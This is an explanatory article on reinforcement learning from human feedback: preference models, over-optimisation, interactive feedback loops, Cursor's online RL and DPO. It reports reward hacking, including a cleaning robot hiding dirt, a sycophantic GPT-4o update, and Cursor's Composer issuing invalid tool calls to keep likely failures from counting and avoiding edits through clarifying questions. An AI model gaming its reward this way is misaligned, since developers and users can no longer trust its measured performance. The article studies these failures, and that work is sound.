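# Reinforcement learning from interactive human feedback: feedback loops, active data collection and reward uncertainty

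## What an agent learns from human feedback, and where interaction comes in

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial agent for tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People judge samples of behaviour, most often by picking the better of two. A model fitted to their judgements then gives any new behaviour a numerical score, and the agent practises until its behaviour scores well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues recount in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that two groups independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011. Experiments in 2017 applied the idea to neural networks that played video games and controlled simulated robots, and RLHF became a standard part of building language models after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

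People can give all their judgements before training, as a fixed dataset, or keep giving them while the agent learns. This matters because the agent soon behaves in ways that nobody had seen when the first judgements were made.

### A cleaning robot and its reward

Take a robot whose job is to clean up an office, an example that Amodei, Olah and colleagues used throughout *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The robot is the agent. At each moment it is in some state (where it stands, what its camera shows) and takes an action, such as rolling forward or lowering the mop. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it chooses the action. The record of one evening's work, state and action by turns, is a trajectory, and a short stretch cut out of that record is a segment. The reward is a number attached to each step. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error,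 for the policy whose trajectories collect the most reward on average, where the total for a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h} \gamma^{h}\, r(s_h, a_h).$$

Here $r(s_h,a_h)$ is the reward for taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

All of this assumes that somebody has supplied $r$. Suppose the designer gives the robot a point for every mess it removes. If a vase stands on the quickest route to the next mess, the robot will probably knock it over, because it loses no points for breaking it. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but then there are short-circuited sockets and damaged walls, and the list has no obvious end. Rewarding the robot for an office in which it detects no mess creates a different problem, because it can disable its own camera or cover the mess with something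 opaque. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking. Some of what the office workers want also takes a lot of effort to check. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but not a stray phone, and for many objects in between, only the people who work there know whether to keep them.

Those same people can usually tell a good evening's cleaning from a bad one when they see both, and RLHF relies on this. Judging is also often easier than showing how to do the task. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that choosing between two answers takes less work than writing an ideal one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that an agent that learns only by copying demonstrations struggles to get better than the demonstrator.

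### From comparisons to a policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model by letting it generate responses, scoring these with the reward model and making high-scoring responses more probable. The terms used for the robot also apply here, with small changes. The prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and the language model is the policy. A robot can go through the same procedure starting from random movements.

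The middle step needs a bridge from choices to numbers. Say the office manager watches two clips. In clip A the robot mops around the vase; in clip B it finishes sooner and breaks it. The manager picks A. That is a preference comparison, and it gives an order without any amount. Most work fills in the amount with the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

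The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when they differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 98% when they differ by 4. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. For language models, people compare two responses to the same prompt. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the scores can therefore shift by a different amount for each prompt without affecting the fit. This means the scores don't show that a response scoring 5 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 3 on another.

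Each comparison carries little information. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The person prefers the longer answer, which could be because it is correct, cautious or written in a fuller style, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. A reward model can separate these explanations only across many comparisons, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that models trained on pairwise choices are prone to attribute a preference to the wrong feature.

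Researchers fit a reward model instead of having people score the behaviour directly, mostly because the policy needs a score for everything it tries. People also find it hard to give consistent numerical scores, and training would stall whenever it had to wait for them. With a reward model, people can answer a modest number of questions in their own time while the policy trains on the model's scores.

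### Optimising against an imperfect score

A misspecified reward ranks some behaviours differently from how people would rank them. The point per mess was misspecified by hand, but a learned reward can be misspecified too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a typical way this happens. Suppose that among the responses people compared, the longer ones were always better. The reward model then learns to score longer responses higher. Optimisation makes the policy's responses longer than any that people judged, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped helping.

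Over-optimisation means pushing the learned reward so far that the result people want gets worse. Measuring it requires knowing the true reward, which no experiment with real people provides. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Making the smaller models larger or training them on more data reduced the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they predicted preferences barely better than chance.

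Something similar can happen in a product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that endorsed nearly anything users told it. The company withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the metrics from the training run had looked healthy.

Researchers usually plot over-optimisation against KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it started as:

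$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

for responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy always gives one particular response that the old policy gave one time in ten, the divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3 (the unit is the nat). Developers commonly build this quantity into training as a penalty, so that the policy maximises

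$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further away to increase reward. The best policy under this objective can be found exactly by multiplying the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. With $\beta = 1$, if one response scores two points more than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 7.4. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method, uses this formula to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

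The penalty does not correct the reward model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like stopping training early and did not increase the true reward achieved at a given divergence, though they caution that this could depend on the training settings. Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n sampling, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

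How far a policy can safely go depends on how much evidence stands behind the reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit in a simplified model where the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the expected improvement over the starting policy cannot exceed

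$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to the prompt at hand. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes data an expensive way to buy room: ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 nats more divergence. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a curve of this shape accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. The derivation assumes, however, that whoever picked the pairs knew nothing about the rewards. A procedure that picks later pairs in the light of earlier answers falls outside it.

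### What "online" can mean

Chen and colleagues explain that, in reinforcement learning generally, an agent learns online when it gathers data by acting and offline when it has only a log of past behaviour. By that usage, most language models trained with reinforcement learning learn online, since they generate new responses throughout training, but people may not have judged any of those responses. Clearing this up requires asking separately who produced the behaviour that people judge, when their judgements arrive, and who chooses what they judge.

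The behaviour being scored may come from the policy in training, an earlier version of it, or unrelated systems. Data is on-policy if the policy being trained produced the behaviour, regardless of who or what scores it. A lot of preference data is not on-policy. For example, Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the preferred responses from one large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one.

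*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares three ways of training that differ in timing, using a large reward model to simulate the human answers.

| Training | Whose behaviour the rater judges | When judgements arrive | What happens to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's (elsewhere, often other systems') | Once, before the policy is optimised | One fit, then frozen |
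| Periodic | That of the policy from the previous round | In rounds | A new fit each round, on all data so far |
| Online | The current policy's | Continually | A small update after every batch |

In their periodic version, each round used 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 comparisons. They then retrained both the reward model and the policy from their initial parameters. Shorter rounds give better results but require more complete training runs. Their online version avoids this repeated retraining by adjusting both models slightly after each batch of 64.

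Feedback collection is passive when people judge whatever behaviour comes up, or a random sample of it, and active when a procedure selects behaviours or questions whose answers are expected to be informative. The online method of Asghari and colleagues is passive because it draws sixteen responses to each prompt and submits two of them at random. A variant with the same timing and source of behaviour is active because it uses an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty to guide the selection of responses. Active collection can also be done without an online loop. Liu and colleagues describe methods from experimental design that select a whole batch of informative comparisons for annotation.

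The most damaging mistake is to confuse on-policy data with fresh human feedback. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, the policy generated new responses at every stage and a frozen reward model scored them. The data was on-policy throughout, but the true reward still fell. Scoring more responses with a frozen model adds no evidence about what people want. If the model overrates long answers, it overrates the new ones too. A person can mark one of those answers down, and refitting the reward model to that judgement can change its scores.

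Gao and colleagues estimated how much refitting the reward model might increase true reward. They found that true reward under reinforcement learning followed $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. If a developer covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh feedback for each, the formula predicts an extra $b\,d \log k$ of true reward. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay constant from round to round and that the distances add up, and which must fail for very large $k$.

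### Ignorance and noise

A reward model may put the chance that people prefer clip A to clip B at 50% for two different reasons. Perhaps nobody has ever compared clips like these, say of a robot carrying a bucket of water through a room full of electronics, and a handful of answers will change the estimate. Or hundreds of people might have compared two equally good ways of mopping a corridor and split evenly, in which case more answers won't change it. A single reward model gives the same output in both cases, although asking more people is useful only in the first. Statisticians use the term epistemic uncertainty for uncertainty that more data can reduce; in RLHF, it is uncertainty about which reward is right. Chen and colleagues observe that the standard procedure ignores this uncertainty, since developers fit one reward and optimise as if it were known.

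The Bradley–Terry formula treats people's answers as noisy. At a reward difference of 2, 12% of answers favor the option with the lower reward, however much the agent has learned. Aouad and colleagues adjust the amount of noise by dividing the reward difference by a noise parameter. Raising that parameter from 1 to 4 means the same difference of 2 yields the expected answer only 62% of the time. The agent can still learn the difference, but it needs more answers. It can estimate the 62% to within about ten percentage points either way from a hundred answers, and to within one from ten thousand, though the next individual answer stays as hard to predict as before. In their analysis, this noise changes the constants in what a policy can achieve but not the dependence on $M$ and $K$.

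Annotators differ in care, expertise and values. Liu and colleagues argue that treating them all as noisy copies of one person can bias the fitted reward, and that somebody has to decide whether the target is an average, a subgroup's preference or each user's own. Answers can also be wrong in a consistent direction, which is a separate problem from disagreement. For example, if the office manager only sees clips that don't show the floor under the desks, a robot that sweeps dirt there will keep winning comparisons, and each answer will make the agent more certain of the wrong reward.

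## How a feedback loop finds and corrects errors in a learned reward

Before comparisons became the usual way to train an agent, some researchers had a person watch the agent work and press one button for good behavior and another for bad. These live ratings already formed a feedback loop, but they were hard to interpret because people rate an action partly by how the agent has behaved so far.

### Learning from live ratings

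TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") learns to predict a trainer's ratings and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a version that runs a loop once per time step. If the trainer has given a rating since the last step, the program compares it with its own prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. If there is no new rating, the program leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped. It then chooses its next action by predicting a rating for each one available.

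A TAMER agent chooses actions using only the next rating it predicts, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner adds up future rewards. Knox and Stone argue that the next rating is enough because the trainer already takes an action's later consequences into account. An office manager who sees the cleaning robot heading for the vase will scold it at once, before anything breaks. The agent therefore doesn't have to work out which of its past actions led to a late penalty. It also needs little random experimentation. If the action with the highest predicted rating is a bad one, the trainer scolds the agent until that prediction drops below the one for another action, which the agent then tries instead.

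In Knox and Stone's earlier paper, *TAMER* (2008), an agent trained this way cleared more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game. The best agents that learned without a trainer needed roughly ten times as long. But they also suspected, though they had not tested it, that a trainer's ratings were a "moving target", because people expect more from an agent as it improves.

### Praise depends on the agent's habits

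MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback on a behaviour depends on what the learner did before in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and to rate every step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took an unnecessarily long detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided them. Each worker saw one of these behaviours for two rounds. In the last round, every dog took the long detour.

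The ratings for the first step of that detour depended on how the dog had behaved earlier. Workers who had been watching a bad dog gave the step 9.8 on average, with a median of 24. Those used to an alright dog gave it −18.3 on average, and those used to a good dog gave it −10.8. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it doesn't explain why one group praised this step and the others punished it. The experiment covers only one step of a toy task, but the difference between the bad-dog group and the other two was statistically clear.

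MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that a rating is closer to what reinforcement learning theory calls an advantage: how much better an action is than what the agent would usually do. In symbols,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what it can expect if it follows the policy from the start.

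Suppose the cleaning robot can ignore a spill (worth 0), wipe it with a dry cloth (worth 4) or mop it properly (worth 10). Wiping has an advantage of about 4 and earns praise while the robot nearly always ignores spills, but it has an advantage of about −6 and earns a scolding once the robot nearly always mops. Praise for mopping also fades as mopping becomes a habit. If the robot otherwise ignores the spill, the advantage of mopping is 5 when it mops half the time and 1 when it mops nine times out of ten, and it approaches zero as the robot mops more often.

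Their algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), puts the trainer's rating $f$ where a standard method would put an estimated advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\alpha$ is the step size. Praise makes the action more probable, scolding makes it less probable, and silence changes nothing. If the ratings equal the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. But trainers have to estimate the advantage from watching the agent.

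Treating the ratings as a fixed reward can produce strange behaviour. Suppose the manager gives the robot 2 points whenever it moves toward a spill and takes away 1 when it wanders off. A learner that adds up rewards can go back and forth indefinitely, earning a point per trip, and never clean anything. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found such "positive reward cycles". A related problem arises when praise fades, because a habit that is no longer rewarded earns no more than doing nothing. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Pilarski and colleagues that used ratings of +0.5 and −0.5 directly as the reward. The agent learned useful policies from consistent trainers and worse ones from inconsistent trainers.

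TAMER also has trouble with fading praise. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a pink ball, praising it with many quick presses that added up to a large rating. They then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after they praised it with a single press, it drove off. The single press gave a smaller rating than the model had learned to predict for staying, so the predicted rating for staying fell below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes the robot more likely to stay.

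COACH learned all five behaviours tested on this robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only those that didn't require combining earlier lessons. The comparison was not neutral, because one of the researchers did the training and deliberately gave less praise over time, which suits COACH. Zhang and colleagues also warn that some trainers mostly praise while others mostly punish, and that instructions can change whether silence means approval. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change during training, still recommends interpreting ratings as advantages.

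Comparisons avoid part of the problem. If the manager has become stricter since last week, they apply the same stricter standard to both clips in a pair and still pick the better one.

### Comparing clips while the agent trains

Live ratings also require the trainer to sit and watch, which is impossible when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the work that brought comparisons to neural networks. Their system runs three processes at once, none of which waits for the others:

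- The agent acts in its environment and updates its policy by reinforcement learning, using the current reward model's scores.
- A program cuts pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, out of the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person. The person picks the better one, calls them equal or says that they can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair.
- Another program keeps fitting the reward model to all the answers so far and passes the new version to the agent.

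Christiano and colleagues changed the Bradley–Terry formula slightly, by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = 0.9 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}} + 0.05.$$

People sometimes press the wrong key even when the right answer is obvious. Under the original formula, if clip A's predicted reward is 10 points higher than clip B's, the probability that a person chooses B is about one in 22,000, so a single mistake would greatly change the fitted rewards. With an allowance for such mistakes, the probability never falls below one in twenty. The researchers also trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged them. In most experiments, they used the models' disagreement to choose which clips to show.

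They tried this on eight simulated robotics tasks, hiding the true reward from the agent. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as simulated answers computed from the true reward. On one task, making a four-legged robot walk, human answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

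Atari games were harder. After 5,500 human comparisons, agents improved a lot in most of the seven games but often fell short of agents trained on the game's score. The system also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward existed, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Across these experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 in human labour and about $25 in computing.

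"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether the loop itself mattered by running a version in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. This version performed poorly. Neither the amount of feedback nor human error can explain the difference, because the number of answers stayed the same and a program supplied them from the true reward. In Pong, a table tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of what makes a good game from the early clips, and the agent optimised that part.

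The experiment provides only limited evidence against fixed datasets, because an agent early in training plays almost at random and its clips contain little worth judging. A fixed dataset with a wider range of play might have done much better.

### Rescoring old experience

Many reinforcement learning methods store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Each entry records a state, an action, the next state and the reward. If the reward model later changes its score for some behaviour, the buffer still contains the old score, and the agent keeps learning from it. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using methods that learn mainly from recent experience, but these methods need far more interaction with the environment.

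*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) fixes outdated rewards by recalculating the reward for everything in the replay buffer whenever the reward model changes. One new answer can therefore change what the agent learns from all its past behaviour, without anyone having to review that behaviour again. Before people give any feedback, the agent explores by seeking out unfamiliar states, so that the first clips people see show varied behaviour.

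Lee and colleagues tested rescoring and early exploration separately on a simulated four-legged walker, with 1,400 comparisons that a program made using the true reward. Rescoring improved performance considerably, and early exploration improved it further. Across three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched the same learning method trained on the true reward. Their reimplementation of the 2017 method, even with up to 2,100 comparisons, did not match its own learning method trained on the true reward.

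In one experiment, human judgements corrected a reward written by hand. A simulated two-legged walker had earned the maximum score on a standard benchmark while using only one leg. It learned to walk on both legs from 200 comparisons made by the researchers themselves.

### One error, step by step

The cleaning robot shows how the loop affects a particular error. Suppose that sweeping up dirt has a true reward of 5 and that the reward model, after many comparisons, also scores it 5. Pushing dirt under a cupboard has a true reward of −4, but nobody has compared it with anything. The model's training comparisons show only that people like floors with no visible dirt, so it scores pushing dirt under a cupboard at 7.

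The optimiser makes the robot hide dirt more often, because the learned reward is 7 for hiding and 5 for sweeping. With a fixed dataset, nothing would stop this. In an interactive loop, the manager starts to see clips of the robot hiding dirt. The model predicts an 88% chance that the manager will prefer hiding to sweeping, because hiding is ahead by 2 points, but the manager picks sweeping.

An answer that the model considered unlikely changes it more than one it expected. In the simplest version of the fitting procedure, the score for hiding falls by the probability that the model had given to the wrong answer, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 1, and with the score for sweeping held at 5, the manager's answers have this effect:

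| Times the manager has picked sweeping | Score for hiding | Predicted chance that hiding wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 88% |
| 1 | 6.1 | 75% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 59% |
| 3 | 4.8 | 44% |

After three answers, sweeping scores higher than hiding, and the optimiser shifts the policy back to sweeping. If the robot learns from a replay buffer, the program also has to lower the reward on every past episode of hiding, or training on the old scores will keep moving the policy back towards hiding.

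The model is still badly wrong, because it gives hiding dirt a score of 4.8 when hiding is worth −4. As the robot gives up hiding dirt, clips of it become rare and the correction stops. This does no harm while the robot can sweep. If its brush breaks and the only alternative to hiding dirt is doing nothing, which scores 0, the robot will start hiding dirt again and the manager will have to object again.

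### Why optimisation exposes overestimates

A reward model scores some behaviours too high and others too low, and optimisation favours those scored too high. If ten behaviours are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring behaviour is overrated by about 1.5 on average. This overestimate grows with the number of behaviours the optimiser can choose from.

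An agent trained on a learned reward tends to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it overrates. If the reward model is frozen, this leads to over-optimisation. In a feedback loop, the same tendency helps people find the model's errors without guessing in advance where they are, because people judge the behaviour the agent produces. If they mark it down, their feedback lowers its score and the agent moves on to other behaviour that the model scores highly. If they confirm the score, the agent has found something they like.

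The best evidence for this comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly made by a program with access to the game score. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen model has an advantage, because it has already learned from all the comparisons that the original model received gradually. The objection to the Pong experiment doesn't apply here, because the comparisons covered skilled play as well as clumsy early play.

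The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the games. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. The comparisons had probably corrected the errors that the original agent ran into, and the new agent took a different path and found others. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation of the reward model only when it was frozen. When they kept collecting answers, exploits appeared in the clips, and those clips lost their comparisons.

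*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a similar test with small language models, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, this model compared new responses from the latest policy, and Wolf and colleagues trained a new, much smaller reward model on the comparisons. After one round, pushing the policy beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats drove the larger model's score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains became small after about three rounds, and none of the methods they tried eliminated over-optimisation.

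Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did better than those trained only on the latest round. This may be because a model trained only on the newest behaviour can start to overrate behaviour that raters rejected in earlier rounds.

### What the loop leaves uncorrected

The agent has to do something wrong before anyone can object to it. In a simulator, such mistakes do little harm, but if a robot breaks a vase to find out whether people mind, their feedback can't undo the damage. Even with continual feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw periods in which the predicted reward rose while the real score fell, especially when some of the feedback was wrong.

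Correcting the reward model also doesn't automatically repair the policy. Wolf and colleagues compared policies that restarted from the initial model each round with policies that continued from the previous round. Those that continued had already learned to exploit an earlier reward model, and their average score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then their responses had lost much of their variety, which left little to select from. Restarting was the most reliable choice, although it discards whatever the policy had learned correctly.

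Underestimates are harder to find than overestimates. Suppose that vacuuming is worth 8 and the reward model scores it 2. The robot will rarely vacuum, so the manager will rarely see it vacuum and the low score will probably go uncorrected. To find such errors, the agent must explore, or somebody must choose questions about behaviour that the policy avoids.

Most importantly, the person has to notice the fault. A manager who can't see under the cupboard will pick hiding, and its score will rise above 7. Christiano and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in their robotics tasks. The standard rewards for those tasks include a penalty for straining the motors, but people can't see that strain in a video, so the researchers removed the penalty. In Q\*bert, an Atari game whose short clips are confusing to watch, their agent never got past the first level with human feedback, though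 it did well with simulated answers.

People can also introduce errors while trying to help. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, human raters tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. The reward model learned to score the first moves of the exploration highly, and the agent got stuck repeating them. Agents trained with human feedback did clearly worse than those trained with simulated feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

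### A coding assistant that learns from its users

The company behind the code editor Cursor runs a loop of this kind on its customers. Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company's own account, that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and that the company trains it on which suggestions people accept.

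No reward model stands between the users and the policy. The developers wrote a formula that turns each reaction into a number. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it pays to make one only when the chance is above 25%.

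The training method requires users' reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can take the next training step. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At an even rate, the service handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests in that time, so a faulty version could reach many people before the next one replaces it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and nearly all of the suggestions that disappeared were ones they didn't want.

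Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands by itself. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. They compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor does not give margins of error for these figures. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor has since moved on to Composer 2, released in March 2026, and Composer 2.5.

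Composer also learned to exploit its reward. It reads files and runs commands by issuing correctly formatted instructions, known as tool calls. The developers had been discarding every example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

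In another exploit, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Such questions are often the right response to a vague request, but Composer was using them to avoid a penalty, and the share of its responses that contained edits fell sharply. The Tab formula shows how this can happen, since doing nothing earns 0 and an attempt with a low chance of success earns less than that on average. Tab's reward was meant to discourage such attempts, but the effect was unintended in Composer, and the developers changed the reward after noticing the drop in their monitoring.

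Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because real users object when they don't get what they need, and each exploit then becomes a kind of bug report. This applies the error-correction argument to a product, but in both of these cases the error was in the developers' formula. More user reactions would have gone through the same formula and rewarded the same exploits, so a developer had to notice the problem and rewrite the formula.

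Users react to most of Composer's edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks and come back to the user only every few hours or less often. The user will then judge a finished result, which should make the feedback clearer, but a faulty policy will have more time to act before anyone sees what it has done.

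## Fixed preference data and fresh outputs compared in language models

Cursor gets reactions to each new version of its model within hours. Many developers of language models have only stored comparisons, and since 2023 they have been able to train a policy directly on these, without a reward model or new responses. This offline preference training is stable and takes little compute. But in most experiments it produces worse policies than training on fresh responses, even when no person has judged the fresh responses. This is puzzling because a response that nobody has judged provides no new information about what people want.

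### Training directly on stored comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. With $Z(x)$ for the factor that rescales the probabilities, this gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Every policy therefore implies a reward: the more probable it has made a response, compared with the starting policy, the higher the implied score. The factor $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training can then adjust the policy itself to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimising

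$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored dataset, $y^+$ is the response people preferred, $y^-$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The two fractions measure how far training has raised or lowered each response's probability. The term $\sigma(\ldots)$ is the probability, under the implied reward, of the choice people made.

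Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$, the implied probability that people choose the preferred response is 80%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is only 53%, and reaching 80% requires changing the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about a million. Small changes in the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) can produce this factor, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over 100 tokens, a change of 15% per token is enough.

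Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is closely related to DPO and penalises the squared distance between the gap (the difference between the two logarithms) and a fixed target. Widening the gap on a stored pair always lowers the DPO loss, but the IPO loss rises once the gap passes the target.

### Responses that nobody compared

Both losses depend only on the probabilities of stored responses, and only on the ratio between the two responses in a pair. Take a prompt that asks for a summary, and say that 73% of people prefer an accurate summary to a vague one. With $\beta = 1$, these two policies have exactly the same DPO loss:

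| Response | Starting policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary (preferred) | 50% | 73% | 7.3% |
| Vague summary (rejected) | 50% | 27% | 2.7% |
| Invented summary (never compared) | one in a million | one in a million | 90% |

Both policies make the accurate summary 2.7 times as probable as the vague one, and the loss depends only on this ratio. But policy B invents its summary nine times out of ten. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 12 nats, compared with 0.1 for policy A.

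Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that this can happen even if the implied reward is almost exactly right for every response the starting policy produces. If the implied rewards for those responses are all slightly too low, their probabilities add up to slightly less than one, and the remaining probability must go to other responses. If the starting policy never produces those other responses, the divergence is infinite.

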